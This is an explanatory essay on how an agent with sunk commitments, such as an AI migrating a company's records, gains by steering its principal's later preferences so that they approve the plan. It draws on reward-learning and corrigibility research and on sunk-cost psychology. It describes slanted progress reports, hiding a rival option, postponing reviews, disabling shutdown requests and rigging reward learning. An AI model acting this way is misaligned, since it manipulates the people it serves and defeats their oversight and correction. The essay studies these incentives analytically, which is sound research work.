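# Agents that steer their principal's future instructions to ratify earlier commitments

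## What does it mean for an agent to steer its principal into approving what it has already done?

An agent steers its principal (the person or body it works for) towards ratification when it influences what the principal will want, so that the principal's later instructions approve a plan the agent has already begun. The agent may be a contractor, an employee or an AI system. It has put money, time or effort into the plan and benefits if the plan goes through, and it can steer the principal without breaking any instructions.

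Suppose a company tells an AI agent to move its customer records from an ageing database to a system sold by supplier A. The agent pays a set-up fee, removes duplicate entries, writes programs to convert the old records to A's format, and starts moving departments across one after another. About halfway through, supplier B releases a system that might suit the company better. Nobody at the company has a settled view of B yet. Over the next few weeks, the managers will read the agent's progress reports, ask it questions, and then either let the move to A continue or tell the agent to switch to B.

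The company is the principal, meaning the person or body whose instructions the agent carries out. An instruction is any request that sets or changes what the agent is to do. We use "agent" here for something that acts on behalf of another. In AI research the word covers anything that perceives and acts, and, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, it "carries no connotation of acting on behalf of another".

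By the halfway point the agent has a commitment to A, meaning resources already spent on A or bound to it that dropping the plan would not fully recover. The list without duplicates would survive a switch, since it is as useful to B as to A, but the set-up fee and the conversion programs would not. They are a sunk cost, past spending that no later choice can recover, including the choice to finish the move to A. How much survives depends on the change. Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, simulated travel-planning tasks in which the user revises the request partway through. Results that were still valid after a typical revision accounted for 43% of the cost of starting again, but when the user replaced the preferences outright, all the later results went stale. A switch from A to B is probably closer to outright replacement.

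Continuation value is the value of finishing a plan minus the remaining costs. For A, that is the value of a working system minus the remaining conversion work. The set-up fee is excluded because the company has paid it whichever way it decides. Tewari's *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026), a theoretical paper from an investment firm, uses the same forward-looking calculation for agents whose plans break down midway. In its basic model, the value of repairing the old plan or making a new one is what that option would achieve, minus the computing it still needs and a penalty for each change that disrupts people who have relied on the old plan. What the agent spent before the breakdown is not counted.

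The company that chose A and the company that will later review that choice are two time-slices of one principal. A time-slice is the principal at one moment, with the preferences it holds then. If the later time-slice reviews the half-finished move and tells the agent to continue, that approval is a ratification. Most ratifications are harmless, because plans often deserve to go ahead and a sensible principal says so. Whether a ratification is harmful depends on how the later time-slice formed its opinion.

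### Four responses to a likely change of course

Suppose that the agent's forecasts show the company drifting towards B. It could do any of the following.

| Response | In the records case | What the company ends up wanting |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the new instruction | The company orders a switch to B, and the agent goes on moving records to A | B, which it does not get |
| Keeping the question from being raised | The agent leaves B's offer out of its reports, or puts off the review until the old database is gone | It would want B if it looked, but it never looks |
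| Changing what the principal wants | Week after week the reports dwell on the things that only A does well, until the managers care about those most | A, sincerely, after looking at B |
| Giving honest advice | The agent sets out what finishing A would still cost, what B offers, and which work a switch would waste | A or B, on a fair view of both |

The subject here is an agent changing what its principal wants, at least when it does so for its own gain. Similar responses are easy to confuse with this.

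*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives a small example of the difference between refusing a request and preventing it. (An agent is corrigible if it leaves its principal able to correct, redirect or stop it.) An AI agent crosses a grid towards a target and has to pass a tile that sometimes triggers a request to shut down. Elsewhere on the grid is a button that disables such requests. With no safeguards, the highest-scoring behaviour is to walk straight to the target and ignore any request. If the designers forbid ignoring requests, the highest-scoring behaviour is to press the button first, so that there is no request to disobey. The designers could penalise pressing the button too, but Hudson argues that in richer settings they cannot list every way of stopping a request, and the agent may find some that they missed. Talking the principal out of making the request would be another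 such way. It would also be hard to ban, since in the records case the agent does it through the same progress reports that the company asked for.

Hiding B's offer and changing the company's priorities both end with the records in A's system, but changed priorities are harder to undo. If the agent has only left the offer out, a salesman from B can fix that with one email. The same email won't change the managers' decision if they have come to care most about features that A happens to have.

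The case where the agent gives the company a false idea of B's price falls in between. The managers still want something cheap and reliable, but they now rank A above B. Whether this counts as changing a preference depends on how the word is used. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) complain that it sometimes covers beliefs and moods as well as likings. The broad sense is more useful here because the company's next instruction depends on how it ranks A against B, whatever changed the ranking.

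Honest advice can change a preference too, so a change of mind after talking to the agent does not by itself show steering. People often welcome such changes. Ashton and Franklin mention that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would prefer to like them, so a system that brought this about would be doing that author a favour. An agent is steering when it influences the principal's later preferences because of what it gains from the change. One can ask whether the agent would have written the same reports if it had no stake in A, but that question alone does not settle exactly where an adviser with a stake in the outcome stops being an honest one.

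### Steering without disobedience

In the records case, the agent can follow every instruction it is given. The company tells it to move records to A and write weekly reports, and it does both. The reports contain nothing false, but they devote a good deal of space to A's audit trail, which B lacks, and to a rival firm that had trouble because it lacked one. By the time of the review, the managers regard an audit trail as essential, so they decide against B and tell the agent to carry on, which it does. A supervisor who compares the agent's conduct with the instructions in force each day will find a perfect match, and the managers, if asked, will truthfully say they are content.

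*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the best-known example of this kind of contentment. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the assistant was rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and it earns more reward by easing her worries about her health than by nagging her to eat vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly, feeling fine about it and endorsing what the assistant did, though the Alice who first asked for help might have been horrified.

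The migration agent is harder to catch than Alice's assistant. Alice's assistant went against her first request, so anyone who remembers that request can see that something went wrong. The migration agent has followed its first instruction throughout, and its conduct fits what the company wanted at the start and what it wants at the end. The only thing missing is a preference for B that the company might otherwise have formed in between. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue more generally in *Constructive Alignment* that a standard checking only whether a system satisfies people's expressed preferences cannot distinguish systems that respect people from systems that win their compliance by shaping what they want.

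We can say that the agent changed the company's mind only if we have some idea of what the company would have wanted otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use as their baseline the preferences a person would have developed if the system had done nothing. Let ξ be the sequence of preferences that a person passes through, π the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), and π₀ the policy of never acting. The agent influences the person if the probabilities P(ξ | π) and P(ξ | π₀) differ. There is an influence incentive if they differ for every policy that scores best on the agent's objective. If they are the same for even one such policy, there is no incentive. Because the definition depends on which policies score best, an incentive can exist even if the agent is too limited to find a policy that exploits it.

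For the records case this baseline is too strict. An agent that never acts writes no reports, so even a completely fair account of B would count as influence. The work itself can also affect the company. Kanwal and Tran review psychological research which found that people often value an option more once they have chosen it, and persist longer with a failing course once they have invested in it. The managers might therefore grow attached to A even if nobody encouraged them to. A better baseline is the unsteered preference, the one the company would have formed if the agent had not tried to influence it. Nobody can observe that preference directly, which is a large part of why steering is hard to prove in any single case.

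### Where the idea comes from

Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) is the usual reference for the idea that a machine can gain by altering the people it serves. Russell's example is an algorithm that picks items for a social media feed and is rewarded when people click. It can get more clicks by learning what people like and showing them that, or by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict and more of the items it picks get clicked. Russell suggested that people with extreme political views are more predictable in this way, and wrote as if feeds were already producing them. The argument alone shows only that such an objective would reward changing people if the system could do it.

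An agent can steer its principal this way without having ambitions. Economists have long studied principals who hire agents with their own interests. In his essay on the problem of control, Russell compares AI assistance with that situation but notes that a robot, unlike an employee, has no interests of its own. It "gains" only by getting a better result on whatever objective its designers gave it. For the feed, that result is clicks, and for the migration agent it might be credit for a completed project. We can calculate how such credit turns earlier spending into a reason to steer.

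In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell extended the worry from feeds to any machine that tries to serve human preferences. Preferences change with experience, so it is unclear whether the machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035, or some average over time. A machine might also make small changes to a person's surroundings that mould their preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. Russell compares this to the way culture and propaganda fit people to existing power structures. The 2024 paper with the Alice example, which Russell co-wrote, turned both points into definitions that researchers can calculate with.

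These accounts leave out the agent's earlier commitments. The feed algorithm gains from any user who is easy to predict, and it has no unfinished project to protect. Commitment gives the agent's influence a particular direction, because the agent gains when the company comes to hold preferences that keep the move to A going.

No published work appears to focus on an agent that has made a commitment and gains by changing the preferences its plan depends on, so the subject has to be pieced together from several literatures. Research on revising plans covers agents with commitments but takes the principal's wishes as given. In Chowdhury's example, a user decides to stay near the airport after the agent has already filtered hotels by location, and the agent only has to work out which results it can keep. Tewari includes a penalty for upsetting people who rely on a plan, but takes its size as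 given and leaves out the strategic behaviour that might produce it. For example, an agent could raise the penalty itself by hurrying more departments on to A's system.

Research on changing preferences covers how preferences can be influenced but not the agent's half-finished plan. Hudson asks whether an agent lets its goal be updated at all, and distinguishes this from Carroll and colleagues' question of which moment's preferences should count. Kanwal and Tran come closest to connecting influence with earlier commitments, since they discuss both the sunk-cost effect and how AI systems influence what people want. But they treat the sunk-cost effect as a fact about how people's preferences change, and it is an inference from their account that an agent could benefit from it.

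## Why does earlier spending give an agent a reason to change what its principal wants?

Work already done on a plan can give an agent a reason to care about its principal's opinion when it had none before. The records case, with invented round numbers, shows how.

### The records case in numbers

Suppose the system the company wants is worth 100 to it and the other is worth 30, since the other database would still hold the records. Either system costs 60 to build from nothing. The agent's score is the value of the finished system, judged by what the company wants at the end, minus what the agent still has to spend.

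At the start, the agent has no reason to prefer A or B. It builds whichever one the company turns out to want and scores 100 − 60 = 40 either way, so it would gain nothing by trying to influence the company.

Then the agent spends 50 on A, and none of that spending helps with B. Finishing A now costs only 10, while B still costs 60. The agent can score 100 − 10 = 90 if the company wants A, but only 100 − 60 = 40 if the company wants B, so the company's preference now makes a difference of 50 to the agent's score.

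How much the agent can gain from that stake depends on how far it can move the company's opinion. If the agent leaves the company alone, and there is a 0.4 chance that the company will come to favor B, the agent's expected payoff is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70. If slanted progress reports would cut that chance to 0.1, the expected payoff would be 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85. Steering would therefore gain the agent 15, the change in probability times the stake (0.3 × 50).

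| Already spent on A | Score if the company wants A | Score if the company wants B | Stake | Worth of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 6 |
| 40 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 12 |
| 50 | 90 | 40 | 50 | 15 |
| 60 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 18 |

The agent's reason to steer the company grows with every payment and is largest once A is finished. Even then, the company might decide to replace A, so the agent still gains if the company keeps liking A.

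A company that wants B at the halfway point is right to switch, because switching gives it 100 − 60 = 40 and finishing A gives it 30 − 10 = 20. The agent's own score is the same in both cases, so an agent that receives an order to switch does best to carry it out. But before the order is given, the agent has a reason to make it less likely.

The company suffers a loss that it will not notice. In the 30% of cases where steering changes its mind, it gets A instead of B. By the preference it would have formed on its own, A is worth 20 and B is worth 40 after costs, so the average loss over all cases is 0.3 × 20 = 6. By the preference it ends up with, however, the company has gained 90 rather than 40. The calculation scores the agent by this final preference because many agents get their reward, bonus or praise at the end of a job. Scoring the agent by what the company wanted at the outset, or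 wants today, would give different results.

### A general formula

Let w be the worth of a system that the company wants and u the worth of one that it does not want. Let c be the cost of building either from nothing, and s the spending on A that is of no use to B. If the company wants A, the agent can score w − (c − s). If the company wants B, the agent can switch and score w − c, or finish A anyway and score u − (c − s), and it takes the better of the two. Subtracting gives the agent's stake in the company's wanting A:

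stake = min(s, w − u)

If steering lowers the chance that the company will want B from p to q, and the effort costs k, then

value of steering = (p − q) × min(s, w − u) − k

In the records case, the smaller of 50 and 70 is 50, and if steering is free, its value is 15. The agent would therefore be willing to spend up to 15 on persuasion that does nothing for the records.

The stake grows one for one with s until it reaches w − u, then stays at that level. If an unwanted system is worth 60 instead of 30, for example, the limit is 40. After the agent has spent 50, a company that wants B would get 60 − 10 = 50 from finishing A and only 40 from switching, so it should finish A anyway. The agent would still score 40 more if the company came to like A, but steering would no longer change which system the company gets, only how pleased it is with the result.

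Only spending that B cannot use counts towards the stake, s. If programs that cost 20 of the 50 worked equally well for B, then B would cost 40 from here and the stake would fall to 30. A refund for leaving A would also lower the stake.

The formula also assumes that A and B are worth the same to a company that wants them, but one may be better. Suppose B would be worth 130 to a company that wanted it. An agent that has spent nothing scores 70 if the company wants B and 40 if it wants A, so it gains by talking up B. An agent that has already spent 50 on A still scores 70 if the company wants B, but it scores 90 if the company wants A, so it gains by talking up A. B would have to be worth more than 150 for that agent to gain by talking up B instead.

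Skill at persuasion can also lead an agent to start work sooner on something its principal has not settled on. An agent that waits for the company's decision before spending anything scores 40 whatever the decision is. An agent that first puts 50 into A scores 40 over the whole project if the company stays with A, but −10 if it switches, because the 50 is lost. With a 0.4 chance of a switch, committing first averages 20. Steering raises that average to 35. If delay lowers the score for waiting from 40 to 30, waiting is still better for an agent that doesn't steer, but an agent that can steer does better by committing at once.

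### Cheaper completion and sunk costs

The agent in the example does not commit the sunk-cost fallacy, which is to count money already spent when choosing what to do next. It considers only continuation value. Charging it for the 50 would lower its two possible scores from 90 and 40 to 40 and −10, and they would still differ by 50. The earlier spending matters because it reduced the future cost of finishing A.

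Two variations on the case show that the agent's stake depends on what A still costs to finish, not on what the agent has spent. In one, a fault wipes out the conversion programs and the set-up fee lapses, so finishing A costs 60 again. The agent has spent as much as before, but its stake is zero. In the other, a previous contractor left the conversion programs behind, so the agent has spent nothing and A costs only 10 to finish. Its stake is 50. An agent that committed the sunk-cost fallacy would instead defend A after the fault and care little about the contractor's programs. Anyone could test which kind of agent they have by varying spending and remaining cost separately.

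Psychologists have had to make the same distinction when studying people. Conlon and Garland (1993), in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, point out that earlier experiments often raised the money spent and the degree of completion together. They describe a research manager with two projects, one that has cost $12 million and is half finished, and another that has cost $200,000 and is a month from the end. If the manager favours the smaller project, past spending is a poor explanation for the choice.

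McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that letting past spending guide decisions is rational in a broad range of situations, because past spending can carry information, people have reputations to protect, or money and time are limited. An agent with a reputation for finishing what it starts might have more than 50 at stake. But the argument for steering also holds for an agent that has no reputation or budget limit and already knows everything relevant about both systems.

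Paul Milgrom and John Roberts discuss a similar case in their chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy*, edited by Alt and Shepsle (1990). A firm rents a computer system and invests in software and staff training that would lose much of their value if the firm switched to an incompatible system. Milgrom and Roberts call profits that an investor would lose by ending one particular business relationship "appropriable quasi-rents", a term they take from Klein, Crawford and Alchian. The agent's 50 is a gain of this kind, since it exists only while the company stays with A.

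In that literature, the party that has already invested is usually the one at risk. Once a supplier has built special equipment for one customer, the customer may use the supplier's weak position to force down prices. Klein and colleagues' example is Fisher Body, a maker of car bodies that protected itself in the 1920s by refusing to build plants next to those of General Motors. An agent that writes the reports its principal reads can instead commit and then try to change the principal's opinion.

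Milgrom and Roberts also use the term "influence costs" for the losses that arise inside organisations when people try to sway decisions for private benefit, when they succeed, and when the organisation tries to control them. In the records case, these would be the agent's effort on slanted reports, the average loss of 6 from wrong decisions, and whatever the company spends on having someone else check the reports. The comparison with office politics is limited because the migration agent's score depends only on how well it serves the company, by the company's final judgement.

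### Learning a goal while pursuing it

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) offers a general theory of why an agent with such an obliging objective would behave this way. It studies agents that learn their goal while already pursuing it. Designers have good reason to want such agents, since it is very hard to write a goal down correctly in advance. But if the agent's score depends on the answers people give about the goal, the agent can gain by changing those answers.

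The theory uses three concepts. A history, h, is the complete record of what the agent did and observed. A reward function, R, represents a goal formally by giving each history a score. A learning process, ρ, is a rule that uses the history to assign a probability to each candidate reward function, written P(R | h, ρ). This definition of a learning process is deliberately broad. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, acknowledges that the definition covers cases few people would call learning, such as an AI system that writes down its own reward function.

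The records case has two candidates, R_A for a company that wants A and R_B for a company that wants B. The learning process treats the company's decision at the review as settling which one counts.

An agent with policy π then has the expected score

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h)

The history h appears in two terms inside the sums. R(h) is how well the agent has done by a given goal R, and P(R | h, ρ) is the probability that this goal is the one that counts. So the agent can raise its score by doing better work or by bringing about a history in which an easier goal counts, and nothing in the formula favours doing better work.

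Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that would limit the dishonest one. The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it might end with is the same whatever the agent does. Otherwise it is riggable. In the records case, the average is 0.6 R_A + 0.4 R_B if the agent leaves the company alone and 0.9 R_A + 0.1 R_B if it steers, so the process is riggable.

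The stronger property is that the process is uninfluenceable. This means that the right goal depends only on the environment, μ, and that the agent's history serves only as evidence about which environment it is in:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h)

Here η is a fixed rule that assigns goals to environments. The agent's actions can help it learn which goal is right, but they cannot change that goal.

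The paper's running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Banking is easier to do well in. The child gets a reward of 10 for banking under the banker's reward function, but only 1 for medicine under the doctor's. Whether the child can rig the process depends on what the parents would say.

If the parents are sure to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, and asking either of them reveals the same fact. If the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can pick a career by picking a parent. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable, because the child cannot make either career more likely by choosing whom to ask. But the choice still matters when the parents disagree, because the right career then depends on which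 parent the child asks, and no prior fact about the family settles it.

The in-between case ends once the child overhears enough to know which parent favours banking, because it can then rig the process. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a post on the same example, notes that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable equivalent that stays stable when extra information arrives. An agent in a company could be in the child's position if it learnt, just before deciding whom to ask for a signature, that the finance director likes A and the head of sales likes B.

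An agent can also manipulate an unriggable process. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent may swap the goals so that it will want its own side to lose. White winning and black winning each still have a probability of one half of being its goal, so the process is unriggable. The agent should still swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The migration agent could do something similar by leaving the overall chance of a switch at 0.4 but arranging for the company to want B only when the work on A has gone badly.

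### Where the inequality comes from

In the career example, Armstrong and colleagues assume that a child can earn reward more easily in banking than in medicine. This inequality gives the child a motive to choose its adviser, because a child who could do equally well in either career would gain nothing by choosing. In the records case, the agent's own spending creates the inequality. Before it spends anything, the agent can score 40 by either goal. Afterwards, it can score 90 by one and 40 by the other.

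Steering therefore benefits the agent only if the process is riggable and the agent has already invested something. The company's opinion was open to influence from the first day, so the process was already riggable, but an agent with nothing invested had nothing to gain from influencing it. In the formula for the value of steering, riggability makes p − q positive and commitment makes the stake positive, so the product is zero if either is missing. This also fits the earlier definition of an influence incentive, which requires every best policy to change the person's preferences. At the start, leaving the company alone is among the best policies. After the first 20 has gone into A, it no longer is, provided that steering costs less than it gains.

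Ordinary conversation is enough to make a process riggable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that gets a reward for granting access to users who enter the right password. If the bot can only ask for the password, it learns whether each user knows it. But if it can say anything, its best policy is to tell every user the password and then let them in. A migration agent's progress reports give it a similar way to influence the people whose answer it is waiting for.

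It also matters when the answer takes effect. *Learning and manipulating learning* borrows the puzzle of two guards, one truthful and one lying, and has an AI system ask them whether people prefer cake or death. The truthful guard's answer sets the system's goal, but only once the system is certain which guard is truthful. If it is almost certain, expects to hear "cake", and would find death much easier to provide, it does best to leave without asking, or to seize the guard and force the other answer. It can take its time, because its goal will not change until it is certain. The migration agent is in this position in the weeks before the review. It can forecast that the company is drifting towards B, but its learning process does not treat a forecast as an instruction, so its goal has not yet changed.

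### Losing by every goal at once

Armstrong and colleagues show that rigging can do more than trade one goal off against another, because it can lead an agent to choose a policy that is worse by every candidate goal. They say that one policy sacrifices reward with certainty to another if every outcome it could lead to is worse, by all the candidate goals, than every outcome the other could lead to.

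Suppose that the child loses 1 point if it asks the mother, whichever career it ends up in. The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child still asks the mother, because it would get 10 − 1 = 9 points as a banker and only 1 as a doctor. But asking the father would have scored higher under either reward function alone, with 10 rather than 9 under the banker's and 1 rather than 0 under the doctor's.

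An agent that gets the highest score under an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. All its policies lead to the same average goal, so a policy that is better by every candidate goal is also better by the average, and the agent would have chosen it. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions makes the highest-scoring policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling keeps the same questions and answers but changes which goals they lead to.

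The proof constructs the bad case. If a process is riggable, there must be a point at which two actions lead, on average, to different goals. The relabelling gives them these scores:

| | Score by goal 1 | Score by goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First action, which leads to goal 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Second action, which leads to goal 2 | 2 | 0 |

The second action is better by one point in each column. But the agent compares the 1 it would get from the first action with the 0 it would get from the second, so it takes the first.

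Because the theorem relies on a relabelling, it shows only that the structure of a riggable process permits an agent to throw reward away like this. Many riggable agents never will, because their actual goals are not arranged in a way that causes the loss.

The records case contains a milder version. Suppose the persuasion campaign lowers the agent's score by 10, from 90 to 80 if the company would want A regardless of the campaign, and from 40 to 30 if it would want B regardless. The agent still runs the campaign, because its expected score is 85 − 10 = 75 with the campaign and 70 without it. This falls short of a sacrifice with certainty, because a company that wants A does prefer a finished A, even with the campaign, to a switch. But the 10 points are wasted whichever system the company should have had.

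The post *Reward function learning* uses the same kind of example and comes closest to describing ratification. Its robot's best policy is worse by both of its candidate goals than simply going to cook. Only the first action in that policy earns any reward, and the later steps "just 'justify' the reward from the first action". They ensure that the robot ends up with a goal by which its first action was good.

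### Pointless questions and avoided ones

Armstrong and colleagues also simulated the career example with an agent that moves around a grid of twelve squares. Money lies one step north of its starting square, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. The banker's reward function gives 10 for taking the money, the doctor's gives 1 for taking the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for each move. The agent learns its goal from the first parent it reaches, and until then it treats the two goals as equally likely.

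The researchers compared this standard agent with a "counterfactual" agent, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. They treated the mother's answer as the correct goal and trained both agents by trial and error, repeating each setup 1,000 times.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learns to do | Its score as it reckons it | Its score by the correct goal | Score of the counterfactual agent |
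|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer from both, either one equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

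In the first row, both agents end up with the money, but the standard agent wastes four moves asking a question whose answer is certain. It has to ask because its learning process makes the banker's goal certain only after it receives an answer. The agent is like an office worker who walks a form over to the one manager sure to sign it.

In the second row, the standard agent avoids asking either parent, because either would tell it to become a doctor, a goal worth at most 1. It therefore keeps its even split between the goals and scores 4.9, which is half of 10 minus 0.1 for one move. Measured by the correct goal, it has achieved nothing and lost 0.1 for the move.

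The migration agent would do the same if its designers made a similar choice. Suppose it has spent 50 on A and is sure that the company would choose B in a review, but its learning process keeps the old probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B until a review takes place. If the review goes ahead, the agent switches and scores 40. If the agent can postpone the review and finish A, it calculates its score as 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20 = 62, while the company, which wants B, gets 20. The same score therefore rewards both postponing reviews and slanting reports.

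The simulation is tiny and meant as an illustration, and both agents' behaviour can be worked out by hand. It is useful because it shows that an ordinary training method does find these policies when they score higher, without any instruction to manipulate anybody.

### Goals the agent cannot move

The counterfactual agent applies a general method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope. If people tell an agent to maximise whatever reward they wrote in an envelope an hour ago, the agent can only find out what it was. If they tell it to maximise whatever the envelope will contain an hour from now, it can write its own reward and put it in. They can instead tell it to maximise what they would have put in the envelope in an hour's time if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but it would learn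 nothing from that note about what the people would have written.

Formally, the designers pick a default policy, π₀, and define the probability of each goal in each environment as

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

The right-hand side does not depend on what the agent actually does. In the records case, the goal could be whichever system the company would have chosen if the agent had sent only plain tables of costs and progress. This is one way to define an unsteered preference exactly. If the company would have chosen B with probability 0.4, the agent's reports cannot change that probability. The agent still scores 90 in one case and 40 in the other, but it gains nothing by steering.

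The choice of default matters a lot. In the grid, only the mother's word counted, and only because the researchers chose walking east as the default policy. For the company, a default in which the agent was never switched on works poorly, because there would then have been no half-finished migration to review. A default of plain tables is better, but it would also rule out good influence. If the agent discovered that A corrupts one record in a thousand and told the managers, their change of mind would not count unless the default reports would have included the discovery. The agent also has to estimate what people would have said in a situation that never arose. Armstrong and colleagues add that designers would first have to define the terms of the process, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

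An agent can have a reason to influence its principal even when its learning process is uninfluenceable. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of a reward function that measures how much the agent's teacher smiles. If the learning process gives this function probability one whatever happens, the process is uninfluenceable because the agent cannot change its goal, but the agent still has a strong reason to drug the teacher.

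This objection applies to the records case. Instead of having the agent learn which of R_A and R_B to pursue, the designers could have given it one fixed goal, which is to leave the company with a system the company values at the end, at the least cost. The agent would get the same scores in every history and act the same way, but it would have nothing to learn and so no learning process to rig. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one cannot tell from the agent's overall reward function whether the learning process was riggable. Their definitions are useful when there is a correct goal for the agent to discover, but not when the specified goal is the principal's own later satisfaction.

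Armstrong and colleagues write in the paper's conclusion that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it "will almost certainly be riggable". A company that may change its instructions halfway is in this position. To remove the riggability by simple means, it would have to settle everything in advance, for instance by declaring its original choice of A final.

By the numbers above, that would be a bad trade. If the choice of A is final, the company gets 20 instead of 40 whenever it would have come to want B, an average loss of 0.4 × 20 = 8. The steering that the rule prevents would have reduced the company's average payoff by 6, plus whatever the agent spent on persuasion. Fixing the instruction gives the company the same result as an agent whose steering always succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a compromise exists, a process that is "almost unriggable"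 but that people can still specify easily and change as they go.

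## How do past commitments change what people and institutions want?

In the records case so far, spending on A has only given the agent a motive to change the company's opinion, and the agent has needed slanted reports to do so. But the spending may also change the company's opinion directly. If managers dislike abandoning work that somebody has paid for, the agent can move them towards A just by continuing the work, even if its reports are fair.

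### Paying for a plan

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports a field experiment at a university theatre. The first 60 people to ask for a season ticket paid a randomly assigned price of $15, $13 or $8. The researchers excluded six people who were buying as couples and counted the tickets the other 54 used over the first five plays. Those who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Everyone held the same booklet of tickets, so the price they had already paid should not have affected how often they went.

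The result is weaker than its fame suggests. The groups no longer differed significantly over the last five plays. The tests for the first five were one-tailed, meaning they checked for a difference only in the predicted direction, and the differences would not have been significant at the usual threshold in two-tailed tests. The price people had paid had no significant effect in the overall analysis.

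The effects were much larger in Arkes and Blumer's questionnaires. In one, students imagined running an airline that had spent $10 million on developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, a rival brought out a faster and cheaper plane. Of the 48 students, 41 said they would spend the remaining money to finish the project. When the company had spent nothing and an employee proposed spending its last $1 million on such a plane, only 10 of 60 agreed.

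This comparison has the flaw that Conlon and Garland found in other sunk-cost experiments. A million dollars finishes a $10 million plane in one version and pays for a $1 million plane in the other. Arkes and Blumer noticed this and ran a version in which the new plane would cost $10 million, and again only 10 of 60 students agreed. But starting the new plane then required ten times as much further spending as finishing the old one. Neither comparison holds both the product and the remaining cost fixed, so some of the difference may reflect sensible judgments about the value of continuing.

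Their cleaner test has a different problem. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. Just over half (33 of 61) chose the $100 trip. But when other students imagined winning a free trip and learning the two prices, 44 of 86 also chose the $100 one, so the price alone may have made that trip look better.

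Experiments with real rewards are mixed too. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people work for a lottery ticket and then offered to exchange it for one that was better in every respect, but 23% kept the worse ticket. People's tendency to overvalue what they own accounted for only about a third of the effect. By contrast, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Economics and Business Review*, describe a study that found the usual effect when people answered hypothetical questions and the reverse when the same people made actual choices.

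Past spending can influence a decision even when someone else spent the money, which matters for the records case. When Arkes and Blumer described the radar project as another company's, 37 of 58 students still wanted it finished, compared with 2 of 37 who favoured starting one. Białek and colleagues also mention experiments in which people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake because someone else had put time and money into baking it. The agent's work on A could influence managers in the same way, even if they never approved any of it.

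Another questionnaire resembles the arrival of supplier B. Students imagined owning a printing company that had just spent $200,000 on either delivery trucks or a new printing press. A bankrupt competitor then offered them a far better press for $10,000. Of those who had bought trucks, 77% would have taken the offer, compared with 53% of those who had bought a press. Arkes and Blumer attribute the difference to a wish not to appear wasteful, since buying the second press makes the first look like a mistake. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a preregistered replication, reproduced the results of two of three later experiments by Arkes on this explanation. Teaching people about sunk costs did not seem to help. About a third of economics students who had covered the topic that term chose the $100 ski trip, a similar share to that among psychology students.

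People can want to avoid wasting what they have spent on a plan without liking the plan any more than before. Arkes and Blumer doubt that investors grow fond of a failing investment, which more often distresses them. But they did find a change in belief. Students whose imaginary company had already paid for most of the radar plane gave it a 41% chance of financial success, while those whose company would be starting it gave it 34%. The researchers could not tell whether optimism made people continue or whether deciding to continue made them optimistic.

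### Responsibility for a choice that went badly

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing plan because of what has already gone into it. In the classic experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play an executive at a company with falling profits. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research, while others read that a colleague had chosen. All of them then saw five years of results, good or bad for the funded division, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave the most to the division they had funded, about $13 million.

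Later attempts to reproduce this have had mixed results. Białek and colleagues cite one study that found escalation in simulated managerial decisions, one that did not find it in marketing, and one that found it among German participants but not Chinese ones. In *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, Singer and Singer (1986) repeated only the condition in which people see their own choice go badly, and observed no escalation. Białek and colleagues ran the full experiment in Polish with 365 people, who put more money into whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had made the first choice.

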